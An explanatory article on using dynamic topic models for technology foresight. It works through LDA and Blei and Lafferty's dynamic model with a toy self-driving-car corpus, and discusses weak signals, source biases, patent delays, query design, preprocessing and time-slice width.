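# Dynamic topic modelling for technology foresight

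## Topics, time slices and weak signals

Dynamic topic modelling is a family of statistical methods for tracking the subjects of a large collection of dated texts over time. The collection, or corpus, might hold every paper on self-driving cars since 2010. An analyst sorts the texts into time slices, such as years, and fits a model that groups related words (or whole documents) into topics. For each slice, the model returns every topic's share of the text and its typical words. People name the topics afterwards, for example labelling "lidar, camera, pedestrian" as "sensing". David Blei and John Lafferty proposed the original dynamic topic model in 2006, and researchers have since developed newer designs.

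### Technology foresight and machine reading

Technology foresight is the systematic attempt to look years or decades ahead at science, technology and their effects on society, usually to help decide what to fund, regulate or prepare for. Its practitioners speak of "futures" in the plural because they try to consider several possible developments instead of relying on one. Much of the work doesn't require a computer. Experts meet in workshops, write scenarios, or scan the horizon, which means searching widely for early signs of change.

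Governments and international bodies commission much of the work in technology foresight. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a guide for policymakers, draws on 129 exercises that ran between 2020 and 2025. Funders also use their own records. The European Innovation Council based the list in *EIC Tech Report 2026 identifies 25 emerging deep tech signals* (2026) on projects it had funded and strong proposals it had not funded. Companies have practised technology foresight since at least the 1970s.

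The main reason to use machine reading is the volume of publications. In *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, built a dictionary of concepts from about 11 million scientific publications. At a minute each, one person would need roughly a hundred working years to read all the abstracts. The JRC's software searched for each concept and ranked the results by how recent the papers were. People then filtered the results, leaving 221 emerging technologies. The Commission and related institutions have used such lists in foresight on subjects including border control and nuclear safety.

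The World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Most of them now use AI in their work and value it mainly for saving time. Saving time is a good reason to use a tool, but it is not evidence that the resulting foresight is better.

### How a static topic model works

The simplest topic models are static, meaning that they ignore dates. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) describe in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* as a hypothetical process for generating texts. The process is useful even if it doesn't match how people write, because a computer can work backwards from the texts to infer the topics likely to have generated them.

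Imagine a writer who owns a fixed number of topics. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, adding up to one. To produce a document, the writer goes through these steps:

1. Choose how many words the document will have.
2. Draw a mixture of topics, say 80% of one and 20% of another. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a rule for drawing proportions that add up to one.
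3. For each word, draw a topic according to the mixture, and then draw a word according to that topic's probabilities.

Six invented headlines about self-driving cars are enough to show how the model works. The analyst keeps only eight words, including "lidar" (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and discards the rest. The model has two topics, which the analyst has named "sensing" and "liability". The numbers are also made up, but they are like those a fitted model returns.

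| Text | Year | Headline | Sensing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2014 | Lidar sensor spots pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 2014 | Camera and lidar disagree over pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 2016 | Camera missed pedestrian before crash | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 2016 | Insurer disputes liability for crash | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | 2018 | Court puts liability on sensor maker | 0.25 | 0.75 |
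| F | 2018 | Insurer loses in court over liability | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Those are the mixtures. The word probabilities belong to the topics and are the same for every document:

| Word | Probability in "sensing" | Probability in "liability" |
|---|---|---|
| lidar | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| camera | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| sensor | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| crash | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| insurer | 0.01 | 0.25 |
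| liability | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| court | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The probability of a word in a document is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's weight in the document times the word's probability in that topic. For "crash" in text C this gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.12. The sensing topic contributes 0.08 of that, so the chance that "crash" came from sensing is two in three. In text D the same word has a 95% chance of coming from liability. LDA handles words that belong to more than one subject by using the other words in the document to infer which topic each one came from.

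In practice, the analyst has only the headlines, so fitting the model means searching for mixtures and word probabilities that make the observed words likely. Text C has three words, "camera", "pedestrian" and "crash". Under its mixture in the table, the probability of drawing those words in that order is 0.204 × 0.170 × 0.120, or about 0.0042. Under text D's mixture, the probability is about 0.0005, nearly eight times lower. The fitting procedure makes such comparisons over the whole corpus, adjusting topics and mixtures together.

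The writer draws a new topic for each word, so a document can belong to several topics at once. The model can represent that Text E is mostly about liability and partly about a sensor. An older kind of model allows only one topic per document, so it would assign Text E to only one of the two.

LDA ignores word order, so it treats "camera replaces lidar" and "lidar replaces camera" as the same text, even though an analyst may need to know which technology is replacing the other. The analyst must also choose the number of topics beforehand. Blei and colleagues claim only that the topics are useful for representing probabilities over words.

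### What the dates add

LDA treats the documents in a corpus as exchangeable. Shuffle the years in the first table and the model returns exactly the same topics.

An analyst can still fit LDA to the whole corpus and bring the dates back in afterwards by averaging the mixtures for each year. A plain average is enough here because every headline has three counted words. The liability topic's share rises from 0.05 in 2014 to 0.55 in 2016 and 0.85 in 2018. A change in a topic's share is the easiest kind of change to find, and some questions require nothing more.

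A change in a topic's vocabulary is harder for a static model to detect. Suppose that, in a larger corpus, the probability of "lidar" within the sensing topic fell from 0.45 in 2014 to 0.15 in 2018, while that of "camera" rose from 0.10 to 0.40. Suppose also that the corpus grew, so that both years contain the same amount of sensing text. A static model has a single word list for all years, so its probabilities will settle near the averages, 0.30 for "lidar" and 0.25 for "camera", which are the figures in the table above. The output therefore doesn't show that cameras overtook lidar.

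Word counts can also mislead the analyst. In the toy corpus, the sensing topic's share fell from 0.95 to 0.15 over the same years, so "camera" fell from 9.6% to 7.7% of all counted words even though its probability within the topic quadrupled. An analyst who tracked only word counts would conclude that interest in cameras was fading, when in fact lawyers had started writing about self-driving cars. The analyst therefore needs to track topic share and word probability separately over time. Blei and Lafferty's model makes this possible by letting word probabilities drift from one slice to the next.

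The set of topics can also change. A new topic may appear, as when texts begin to discuss remote operators who take over a stuck car. A topic may split, as when discussions of insurance premiums and of criminal trials of safety drivers come to share little vocabulary. A topic may also disappear. A model with two fixed topics, sensing and liability, can only place the remote operators under one or both of them. For foresight, this is probably the most serious of the limitations, since clients are usually paying to hear about new subjects.

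The kinds of change are easy to confuse in real data. Eulaerts and colleagues describe a typical false alarm in which an old technology gets a new name and the software flags it as emerging, although only the vocabulary has changed.

One remedy is to compare texts by meaning instead of by shared words. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. "Robotaxi firm expands" and "driverless cab company grows" have no word in common, but a good embedding places them close together. A usual measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The arrows (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way and score 1, (3, 1) and (1, 3) score 0.6, and arrows at right angles score 0. Real embeddings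 usually have hundreds of numbers, which people cannot interpret individually. Embedding-based topic models look for clusters of documents in this space and then work out the typical words for each cluster.

### Weak signals

The term "weak signals", which foresight analysts use for what they hope to detect, comes from business strategy. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) starts from the observation that most of the firms caught unprepared by the petroleum crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate crises on the lack of such systems.

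Ansoff argued that planning needs good information, which comes late. A firm that waits for it will keep being surprised, but if it acts on vague information it cannot plan in any detail. *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) traces how Ansoff developed the idea of weak signals. By 1982 he was defining them as warnings, events and developments "still too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact". He also described five levels of knowledge that managers pass through: a sense of turbulence, then the source of the challenge, its shape, the possible responses, and finally their outcomes. An insurer watching self-driving cars might at first sense only that motoring is about to change, and learn much later that liability is moving from drivers to manufacturers. Ansoff advised firms to match their response to their level of knowledge, first watching,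 then taking cheap steps that keep options open, and committing money as the signal strengthens.

Later writers used the term so freely that it began to lose a clear meaning. Much of the debate took place in Finland, in Finnish. Hiltunen reports that one critic, Moijanen, reviewed the definitions in 2003 and found that authors agreed only that a weak signal is the first sign of a possible change. They disagreed on whether the signal was the change itself, a cause of it or evidence for it, and on whether a signal could exist without someone to interpret it.

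Hiltunen's own answer, in a 2008 article that the thesis reprints, was to separate three things. The *issue* is what is happening in the world, which can be measured by counting events. The *signal* is the visible trace of the issue, such as a news story or a photograph, and is measured by the number of traces and their prominence. The *interpretation* is how clearly an observer understands what the issue and its signals mean for the future. Her example was a story in Finland's main newspaper about twelve H&M clothing shops that had begun to sell second-hand clothes. The story was prominent, filling a quarter of a page, but the issue involved only about 1% of the chain's shops, and she could not tell whether it foretold anything. She classed the example as weak on balance, but conceded that nobody can measure such strength accurately.

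This separation matters in text analysis because a corpus contains only traces. The share of a robotaxi topic measures how much people write about robotaxis, not how many there are. Hiltunen calls it hype when the traces outgrow the issue and censorship when somebody suppresses them. A topic model fitted to the texts alone cannot distinguish either from a real development.

The term "weak signal" is still used loosely. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, follows Hiltunen in defining it as the first symptom of a change that may become significant, and adds that it should strike the observer as strange or even ridiculous. Eulaerts and colleagues use a much narrower measure, taking a surge in scientific papers as a proxy for a new technological development, though a subject with a surge of papers is arguably no longer very weak. In *Contextualising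 weak signals*, Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) make the more basic objection that the usual theory neglects the context and position of the people who perceive a signal, because it assumes that signals grow in a line from embryo to full-blown trend.

All these definitions share the difficulty that a weak signal's importance becomes clear only afterwards. This more or less follows from the concept, since if an observer could already tell what a sign meant, it would be a strong one. Hiltunen allows that a weak sign may strengthen or vanish, and at the start the two cases can look identical. In the toy corpus, liability had a 0.05 share of the two 2014 headlines, neither of which mentioned insurers or courts. That share looks like the start of a major theme only in light of the 2018 texts, and in a real corpus a dozen other faint themes would have looked just as promising in 2014.

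A list of famous weak signals that somebody noticed in time proves little, because whoever compiled it knew how things turned out. Judging a detection method also requires knowing its false alarms and the developments it missed. Ansoff's cheap first steps make sense in this light because they let a firm respond to several weak signals at once, knowing that most may come to nothing.

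## Choosing the question and building the corpus

A topic model can only find what is in its corpus, so the analyst must decide early which texts to collect. The choice depends on who will use the results and for what. A question like "Where are self-driving cars heading?" is too vague to guide it. A lidar manufacturer deciding whether to keep investing needs to know what engineers are building, while an insurer deciding whether to sell policies to car makers as well as drivers needs to know how courts and legislators are assigning liability.

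Before collecting any texts, it is worth writing down the decision the study will inform, its deadline and a finding that would change it. Suppose the manufacturer would cut its investment only if cameras were displacing lidar in new designs. The study then needs engineering texts, and newspaper opinion about robotaxis is mostly irrelevant. Mühlroth and Grottke (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Innovation*, automated nearly every step of spotting new technologies, but they had an expert set the search terms, types of source, period and update interval to suit the firm's goals.

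### What each source measures

WIPO's *Future of Transportation* (2025), a report from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, offers a rough guide to choosing sources. It uses patents and scientific papers to look for "technology push", where a technical advance comes before any demand for it. It uses regulations, press releases and statements by chief executives to look for "market pull", where customers or regulators create the demand. The lidar manufacturer's question is mainly about push, and the insurer's is mainly about pull.

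| Source | What it measures | Usual delay | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Research activity | Months to years after the work | Favours publishable results and fashionable subjects |
| Patents | Investment in inventions that firms want to protect | About 18 months after filing | Misses trade secrets; one invention can produce many documents |
| News | What editors think readers want | Hours or days | Follows accidents, launches and press releases; repeats agency stories |
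| Social media | What active users choose to post | Minutes | A few accounts dominate; follows events and publicity |

Publication delays can distort comparisons of how early a technology appears in different sources. Mühlroth and Grottke fitted topic models separately to papers and patents for three technologies. Blockchain emerged in papers in 2014 and in patents in 2015, and the 3-D printing of living tissue emerged in papers in 2008 and in patents in 2009. Edge computing, which processes data near its source instead of in a distant data centre, emerged in both in 2016. But Mühlroth and Grottke dated documents by publication, and patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing. That delay alone could explain a one-year lag, so the inventors may have been no later than the researchers.

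Social media has almost no delay, but many posts are not about technology. For *Mapping Technological Futures*, Skórski, Landowska and Rajda (2025) collected 1.46 million posts that about 400 technology influencers had published on X between January 2021 and March 2023. They sorted the posts into 100 topics with BERTopic, an embedding-based topic model, to learn which technological futures the influencers anticipated. One of the largest topics, with 22,485 posts, was "War, Ukraine, and Trump People". The smallest, with 7,633 posts, was "Robotics, Robot, and Ronald Van Loon", partly named after one of the influencers. Several other topics consisted of thanks and congratulations.

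A separate topic was sensibly named "Robotics, Robot, and Engineering", but one account had written 70% of its posts (7,502, against 951 from the next most active account). The topic's curve therefore largely reflected that account's posting habits rather than wider interest in robotics. Attention to climate change peaked during the World Economic Forum in January 2022 and again during the COP27 summit that November.

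The posts about the war did resemble one another, so the clustering was not at fault for any of this. The corpus also suits the question that Skórski and colleagues asked, which was about influencers, but it would suit the lidar manufacturer badly. An analyst who has to use such posts can limit how many each account contributes, or count how many accounts mention a subject rather than how many posts do.

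Company publicity has a similar effect. Jeong, Yoon and Choi (2022), in *Time-aware topic identification in social media with pre-trained language models*, gathered 2.8 million posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Tesla. Posting peaked when the company released or announced a product or feature, such as the Model 3 in spring 2016 and its "full self-driving" function that October. These peaks are useful for studying customers' reactions, but as evidence about the technology they mainly reflect the timing of Tesla's launches.

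### Patent delay and the false collapse

The 18-month delay most distorts the end of the series, the part a foresight analyst most wants to see. Suppose inventors file a steady 1,000 applications a year on self-driving cars, and patent offices publish each one exactly 18 months later. An analyst who searches on 31 December 2026 and sorts the results by filing year will find all 1,000 applications from 2024, the 500 from the first half of 2025, and none from 2026. A chart of these counts will show filings falling to zero, even though inventors are still filing at the same rate.

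WIPO's *Counting Patent Data*, a practical handbook, shows the same sharp drop in a real collection of drone patents, in the count of first filings between 2015 and 2017. It warns that the gap can reach two years or more, and recommends cutting the last two to three years from the chart and telling readers why. Topic shares are distorted less than counts if documents on all subjects are published equally quickly, but the last time slices still rest on fewer documents.

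Sorting patent applications by publication date makes every slice complete and so avoids a false drop in the most recent ones, but each slice then describes inventions that are already at least a year and a half old. It also obscures when an invention first appeared, because an applicant may spread follow-up applications for it over several years and countries. In the drone data, first filings dipped and rebounded between 2007 and 2010, while the count of all applications rose steadily. The date of the first filing is the better choice for studying when firms began investing in a technology.

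### The search query and shifting names

Most corpora begin with a search query made up of names for a technology, and those names go in and out of fashion. In the invented figures below, authors write 1,000 texts about self-driving cars in each year shown, and each text uses only one name for them.

| Name | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| driverless car | 600 | 250 | 100 |
| autonomous vehicle | 400 | 700 | 500 |
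| robotaxi | 0 | 50 | 400 |

A search for "driverless car" suggests that interest has fallen by five-sixths. A search for "autonomous vehicle" shows a boom and then a decline, while a search for "robotaxi" suggests an exciting new technology. Interest has actually stayed flat, but the analyst can see this only by searching for all three terms together.

The names aren't exact synonyms either, although people use them interchangeably, as Fernández Llorca (2021) explains in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*. "Driverless" implies that nobody is at hand to take over, while "automated" covers anything from modest assistance to full automation. The engineering body SAE International avoids "self-driving car" and "driverless car" in J3016, its standard defining the levels of driving automation, and discourages "autonomous vehicle", according to the American National Standards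 Institute (ANSI, 2018). Yet the public took up "autonomous", an SAE expert told SAE Update (2022). A query that works for newspapers may therefore work badly for engineering documents.

A name can also be tied to a particular subject, so leaving it out of the search distorts topic shares as well as totals. *The Self-Driving Car* (2022), a review of writing on artificial intelligence and law, found "driverless" in discussions of laws that require a human driver. A search without that word would probably miss part of the legal debate and make the texts seem more technical than they are.

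A narrow query can miss many relevant papers. For *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) searched for papers on artificial intelligence and the safety of self-driving cars, using several synonyms for each concept, and ended up with 59. Of these, 63% used "autonomous vehicle", 20% "automated vehicle", 19% "self-driving" and only 3% "driverless". A search using only the most common name for each concept would have found 36 of the 59.

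Software can suggest synonyms, but someone should check them. Mühlroth and Grottke take suggestions from ConceptNet, an online database of related terms, and let an expert choose among them. Their example starts from "autonomous driving" and adds, among others, "self-driving", "self-governing" and "superautonomous", each combined with words such as "car" or "vehicle". The search would still miss a paper that used only "autonomous vehicle" or only "driverless car".

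A broad query, by contrast, retrieves irrelevant papers. "Autonomous vehicle" also brings in papers about submarines and drones, and others that mention self-driving cars only as an example. Nascimento and colleagues had 86 papers left after removing duplicates and material such as book chapters, and they rejected 27 as irrelevant on closer reading. When there are thousands of documents, reading a random sample from each year will show roughly what proportion is irrelevant and whether that proportion is changing.

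To find out what a query misses, the analyst needs relevant texts gathered without it. For example, the analyst can take every paper from a general transport conference, pick out by hand those about self-driving cars, and measure what fraction the query retrieves in each year. If it retrieves 90% in 2014 and 60% in 2024, a literature of constant size will appear to shrink by a third. A quicker check is to chart the hits for each name for the technology separately. If one name fades while another grows, that is a sign that authors have changed their vocabulary.

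Long studies need to repeat the search to catch papers published since the first one. The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) searched in two phases for this reason. If the later search includes a new name for the technology, the analyst should also search all the earlier years for that name. Otherwise, adding it will cause a jump in the number of papers found.

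### Changes in coverage and duplicates

Even a perfect query can return a false trend if the database has changed or is incomplete. Until 2001 the United States published patents only when it granted them. When it began publishing applications as well, the number of American documents jumped, which WIPO's handbook calls a reporting effect. Around the same time, Australia recorded international applications that merely named the country as if they were Australian applications, which inflated its figures for about three years. The handbook also describes a study of South-East Asia in which patent counts alternated between peaks and almost nothing, because PATSTAT, a widely used patent database, had very limited coverage of the region's national collections.

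News archives pose the same problem when they add or lose a newspaper. If an archive adds a legal weekly in 2017, liability will seem to surge that year, and dividing by the total number of articles won't help, because the new articles differ in subject from the old ones. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping only publications that the archive covers for the whole period. The drawback for foresight is that this excludes new publications, which may be where people first discuss a new subject.

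Searches across several databases can return many duplicates. When Nascimento and colleagues combined the results from seven databases and removed the duplicates, only 97 of 230 records remained. Patent collections also contain repeated material, because an applicant may file the same invention in many countries, and each office may publish both the application and the granted patent. These related documents form a patent family. The 15,776 applications in WIPO's drone collection go back to 9,358 first filings, and their families contain 49,508 publications in total, including 340 in one family. If a topic model were given all of these publications, one inventor's repeated wording would appear as a major theme, so analysts usually keep one document per family.

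Syndication is the main source of duplicates in news. One agency story may run in 40 newspapers, each with its own headline. If a topic normally has six articles a year, such a story raises the count to 46. Local editors also trim and rewrite the story, so a search for identical texts will miss many copies. The analyst has to look for long runs of shared words instead.

Whether to delete the copies depends on the question. Hiltunen's distinction between an issue and its signals helps here, because forty copies of a story show how visible it was but add almost no evidence of how much was happening. A sensible compromise is to keep the earliest copy in the corpus and record the number of others in its entry. The same applies to social media, where Skórski and colleagues counted 1.46 million posts but only 1.2 million different texts.

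### Preparing the words

The analyst builds the vocabulary for a word-counting model such as LDA through a series of choices that are easy to overlook afterwards. The first is the list of stop words, which are words too common to be informative, such as "the" and "of". Specialised texts need a longer list. In *Technical Progress Analysis Using a Dynamic Topic Model for Technical Terms*, Iwata, Matsuda and colleagues (2020) studied 51,340 Japanese patents on lighting. They removed legal phrases like "above-mentioned" and very frequent words like "invention" and "diagram" that were uninformative about the technology. If such words stay in, the model can produce a topic made up of patent jargon.

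Next, the analyst usually merges the forms of a word. Lemmatisation reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "crashes" and "crashed" both become "crash". Stemming more crudely chops off endings. A common stemmer turns both "insurer" and "insurance" into "insur", which is unhelpful if the study is about who pays. Mühlroth and Grottke chose lemmatisation for this kind of reason.

Joining word pairs preserves meanings that single words lose. A "safety driver" sits in a self-driving car during tests, ready to take over, but "safety" and "driver" separately could come from any article about road accidents. Iwata and colleagues used software that kept long technical terms whole, because the standard Japanese tool would have split "light-emitting diode" in two.

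Routine cleaning can unexpectedly remove important information. Many analysts delete numbers, which turns both "Level 2" and "Level 4" into "level". In SAE's scheme, the driver must constantly supervise a Level 2 system, while a Level 4 system needs no human help within the conditions it was designed for. For many questions, this distinction matters most. Jeong and colleagues kept only phrases of 6 to 40 characters, which would exclude "lidar" on its own because it has only five.

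The riskiest choice for detecting weak signals is the minimum-document threshold, which removes any term that appears in too few documents. The name of a new technology is rare at first, and if the threshold removes it, no later step can recover it. A threshold is still useful because most rare terms are misspellings, stray names or file-conversion errors, and a model can't learn much from a word that appears only twice.

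Thresholds for removing terms vary widely. Mühlroth and Grottke dropped terms that occurred in fewer than three documents or in more than 90% of documents. Iwata and colleagues kept only terms that appeared more than 100 times over 14 years, which left 1,792. That was reasonable for helping the patent office revise its classification codes, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor filter for weak signals. Jeong and colleagues removed terms that occurred five times or fewer, reasoning that more frequent terms with similar meanings would stand in for any that mattered. This is plausible for an established subject, but a really new one may not have similar terms yet.

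Setting the minimum document frequency as a percentage can remove more words than expected. In a corpus of 6,000 documents, a minimum of 0.5% removes every word that appears in fewer than 30 documents. If a topic began two years ago and has produced six documents a year, it will lose every word that appears only in those 12 documents.

A threshold can also make a method look better in hindsight than it was. Suppose "remote operator" occurs in two texts in 2015, two in 2016 and forty in 2020, and the threshold is five texts. An analyst working in 2020 keeps the term and can trace it back to 2015, but at the end of 2016 the same method would have dropped it. The analyst should therefore run any backtest by applying the threshold at each past date, using only the texts available then.

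A low threshold and a long stop-word list are probably the safest combination for foresight. The analyst should also save the list of deleted terms and read through those that occur only in the latest slices, which takes an afternoon at most for a modest corpus. Embedding-based models need less of this preparation because they process whole sentences. Skórski and colleagues, for example, removed only web addresses, e-mail addresses and account names before clustering. But the words that describe each cluster are still chosen using word counts, so a threshold at that stage can hide a new term from anyone reading the results.

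### How wide to make the slices

Narrow time slices can give earlier warning and finer timing, but each contains fewer documents. Suppose a corpus of 6,000 documents is spread evenly over ten years, or 600 a year. A topic that accounts for 1% of them would average six documents a year. Even if the topic's true share never changes, the actual count will vary by chance. Its standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of documents in a slice and *p* is the topic's share. Here that is √(600 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.4, so counts between four and eight are unremarkable.

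| Slice width | Documents in slice | Expected in topic | Chance variation | Chance of an empty slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1,200 | 12 | 3.4 | almost none |
| One year | 600 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| One quarter | 150 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 22% |
| One month | 50 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 61% |

With quarterly slices, the topic would be absent from about nine of the forty quarters and would seem to disappear and return repeatedly. Yearly slices are better but still noisy. A steady topic has about a 5% chance of gaining six or more documents from one year to the next, which looks like a doubling. In a model with fifty topics of this size, two or three would appear to double every year by chance. The real noise is usually worse, because the calculation assumes that documents are independent, but authors copy, answer and cite one another.

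Slices can also be too wide. With two-year slices, an analyst may wait nearly two years to see a topic that appeared at the start of one, and won't see a rise and fall within the same slice. The deadline of the decision limits how wide the slices can be. An insurer that revises its products every January gains little from monthly slices, but can't use a method that reports every other year.

Larger corpora ease the trade-off. Iwata and colleagues divided their patents into 14 yearly slices of about 3,700 each, so a topic with a 1% share would have 37 patents a year, give or take six. A topic with a 0.1% share would have only about four. The important quantity is the expected number of documents in the smallest topic of interest, which is low for weak signals by definition.

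Most corpora are spread unevenly over time because interest in a new technology normally grows. The same 6,000 documents might include 150 from the first year and 1,500 from the last. A 1% topic then has 1.5 documents in the first yearly slice, as few as in a quarterly slice of the even corpus. The analyst can merge the sparse early years into one wider slice, as long as the model and the charts account for the unequal widths. The last slice also needs checking because it may be incomplete. Jeong and colleagues' data ended on 1 October 2019, so their final yearly slice covered only nine months.

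## Fitting topics whose words drift over time

LDA gives each topic a single word list, so it can't show cameras overtaking lidar within the sensing topic. The standard remedy is the state-space dynamic topic model, which Blei and Lafferty (2006) introduced in *Dynamic Topic Models*. It gives each topic a separate word list for every time slice, and each list is a slightly altered version of the one before. The model is called state-space because it treats the topics as a hidden state that changes over time and the words in the documents as noisy observations that depend on that state.

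### Small random steps

Blei and Lafferty make a topic's word probabilities drift by adding a small random number each year to each word's natural parameter, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability to that of a reference word. Natural parameters can take any value. If the random numbers were added directly to the probabilities, a probability could fall below zero, and the topic's probabilities would no longer add up to one.

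Take the toy example in which "camera" overtook "lidar" within the sensing topic, and suppose that the other six words stayed the same. With "court" as the reference word, the natural parameters are:

| Word | Probability, 2014 | Natural parameter, 2014 | Probability, 2018 | Natural parameter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lidar | 0.45 | 3.81 | 0.15 | 2.71 |
| camera | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 3.69 |
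| court | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

A function called softmax turns natural parameters back into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each parameter and divides the result by the total for all the words, so the probabilities always add up to one. For "camera" in 2014, *e* to the power 2.30 is 10 and the total is 100, which gives 0.10. If the parameter for "camera" rises by 0.69, the 10 becomes 20 and the total becomes 110. The probability of "camera" rises to 0.18, and that of "lidar" falls from 0.45 to 0.41 although its own parameter hasn't changed.

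The model's main assumption is that natural parameters take a random step between slices:

β(*t*, *k*) | β(*t* − 1, *k*) ~ N(β(*t* − 1, *k*), σ²*I*)

Here β(*t*, *k*) is the list of natural parameters for topic *k* in slice *t*. Each new list follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the previous slice's list. The variance σ² sets the typical size of the change between slices, and *I* means that each word's parameter changes independently. With σ² = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.1, so a typical change shifts a word's probability relative to the others by about 10%.

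A matching chain lets the topic shares drift. A list α(*t*), with one number per topic, describes the typical mixture of topics in slice *t*:

α(*t*) | α(*t* − 1) ~ N(α(*t* − 1), δ²*I*)

The whole hypothetical process for writing the texts of one slice is then:

1. Move every topic's natural parameters by a small random step.
2. Move the typical mixture by a small random step.
3. For each document, draw a mixture that varies randomly around the typical one, and use softmax to turn it into proportions.
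4. For each word, draw a topic from the document's mixture, and then a word from that topic's current list.

Without the first two steps, each year would have a separate topic model, and nothing would connect topic 5 in 2016 with topic 5 in 2017. The chain makes the later topic a continuation of the earlier one by definition, so the analyst doesn't have to match topics afterwards.

To simplify the derivation of their fitting method, Blei and Lafferty leave out the second chain and draw the mixtures from a fixed Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA. With this version, the analyst gets the topic shares by averaging the mixtures in each slice, as with a static model.

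### Why exact inference fails

Fitting the model means finding the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible history of the topics in light of the texts. Even LDA needs an approximation for this, but its individual steps are easy because combining a Dirichlet distribution with word counts gives another Dirichlet distribution. The dynamic model uses Gaussian distributions, which don't yield any standard distribution when combined with word counts. Computing the posterior exactly would require integrating over all the hidden quantities at once, and Blei and Lafferty's experiment had about 38 million natural parameters (20 topics × 120 time slices × 15,955 words).

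Blei and Lafferty instead use a variational method, which picks a simpler family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. To get a convenient family, they pretend that each natural parameter in each slice has been measured with some Gaussian noise. If those measurements were real, a Kalman filter, a 1960 method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, would solve the problem exactly.

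The computer therefore looks for the imaginary measurements that bring the filter's output closest to the true posterior. It first estimates which topic each word in each document came from, and uses these estimates to calculate an expected count for every word in every topic and time slice. It then adjusts the imaginary measurements to fit those counts, runs the filter, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing much.

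The filter first runs forward, from the earliest slice to the latest. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the new measurement. The weight on the new measurement is

(*V* + σ²) / (*V* + σ² + ν²)

where *V* is the variance of the previous estimate (how uncertain it was), σ² is the drift variance and ν² is the variance of the measurement noise. The filter then runs backward from the latest slice to the earliest, averaging each forward estimate with the revised estimate for the following slice. The weight on the following slice is *V* / (*V* + σ²), where *V* is now the variance of the forward estimate being revised.

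### Drift variance and the speed of trends

Suppose a word's natural parameter suddenly jumps when the previous estimate has a variance of *V* = 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.07. With a drift variance of 0.01, the weight on the new measurement is 0.03 / 0.10, so the estimate moves 30% of the way toward that measurement. With a drift variance of 0.11, the weight is 0.13 / 0.20, so the estimate moves 65% of the way.

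If the whole rise of "camera" happened in 2018, the word would go from 10 times to 40 times as probable as "court" in one year. The forward estimate for 2018 would be about 15 times with the lower drift variance and 25 times with the higher. If the jump lasted, the estimate would cover 77% of the distance after four slices with the lower variance and 99% with the higher.

The drift variance, which the analyst usually chooses before seeing any results, partly determines how fast a trend can appear. A low value hides sudden change, while a high value lets in more of the chance variation from small time slices. Fitting the model with several values is a sensible way to check whether a trend's timing depends on this choice.

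A low drift variance holds back the estimates for rare words most, because there is less evidence to set against it. Suppose that last year's estimate implies two occurrences of "teleoperation" this year, and the texts contain eight. If we treat the occurrences as independent random events and use the same *V* of 0.02 and drift variance of 0.01, the most probable estimate rises by only 18%. For a word with the same fourfold increase, but from an expected 200 occurrences to 800, the estimate would rise to 3.8 times its old value. With a drift variance of 0.11, the rare word's estimate would rise by 78%, still far short of fourfold, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for weak signals.

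### Hindsight in the fitted curve

The backward pass makes each estimate more accurate by also using evidence from later years. That suits a historian, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how early a trend was visible.

In the example with the lower drift variance, the 2017 texts show no sign of a change. But the backward pass gives the 2018 estimate a weight of two-thirds. Because that estimate has moved by 30% of the jump, the 2017 estimate moves by 20%. Adding another year of texts changes the earlier estimates again. The table shows how much of the jump appears in each slice if the jump lasts. Its figures assume that the imaginary measurements stay fixed, which they would not in a full fit.

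| Slice | Forward estimate at the time | Fitted to texts up to 2018 | Fitted to texts up to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 2018 | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 2019 | 51% | n/a | 51% |

A model fitted in 2019 will show a gentle rise that was well under way in 2017, but the same model fitted in 2017 would have shown a flat line. The later curve is therefore not evidence that the model could have given a year's warning. The newest point on the curve, by contrast, understates a real jump because no later slice has corrected it yet.

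Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *Modeling Dynamic Topics in Chain-Free Fashion by Evolution-Tracking Contrastive Learning*, using output from earlier dynamic models on *New York Times* articles from 2012 to 2022. One topic has "covid" among its top ten words in both 2017 and 2018, before the disease existed. They argue that this happens because chaining pushes a topic to use similar words in every time slice.

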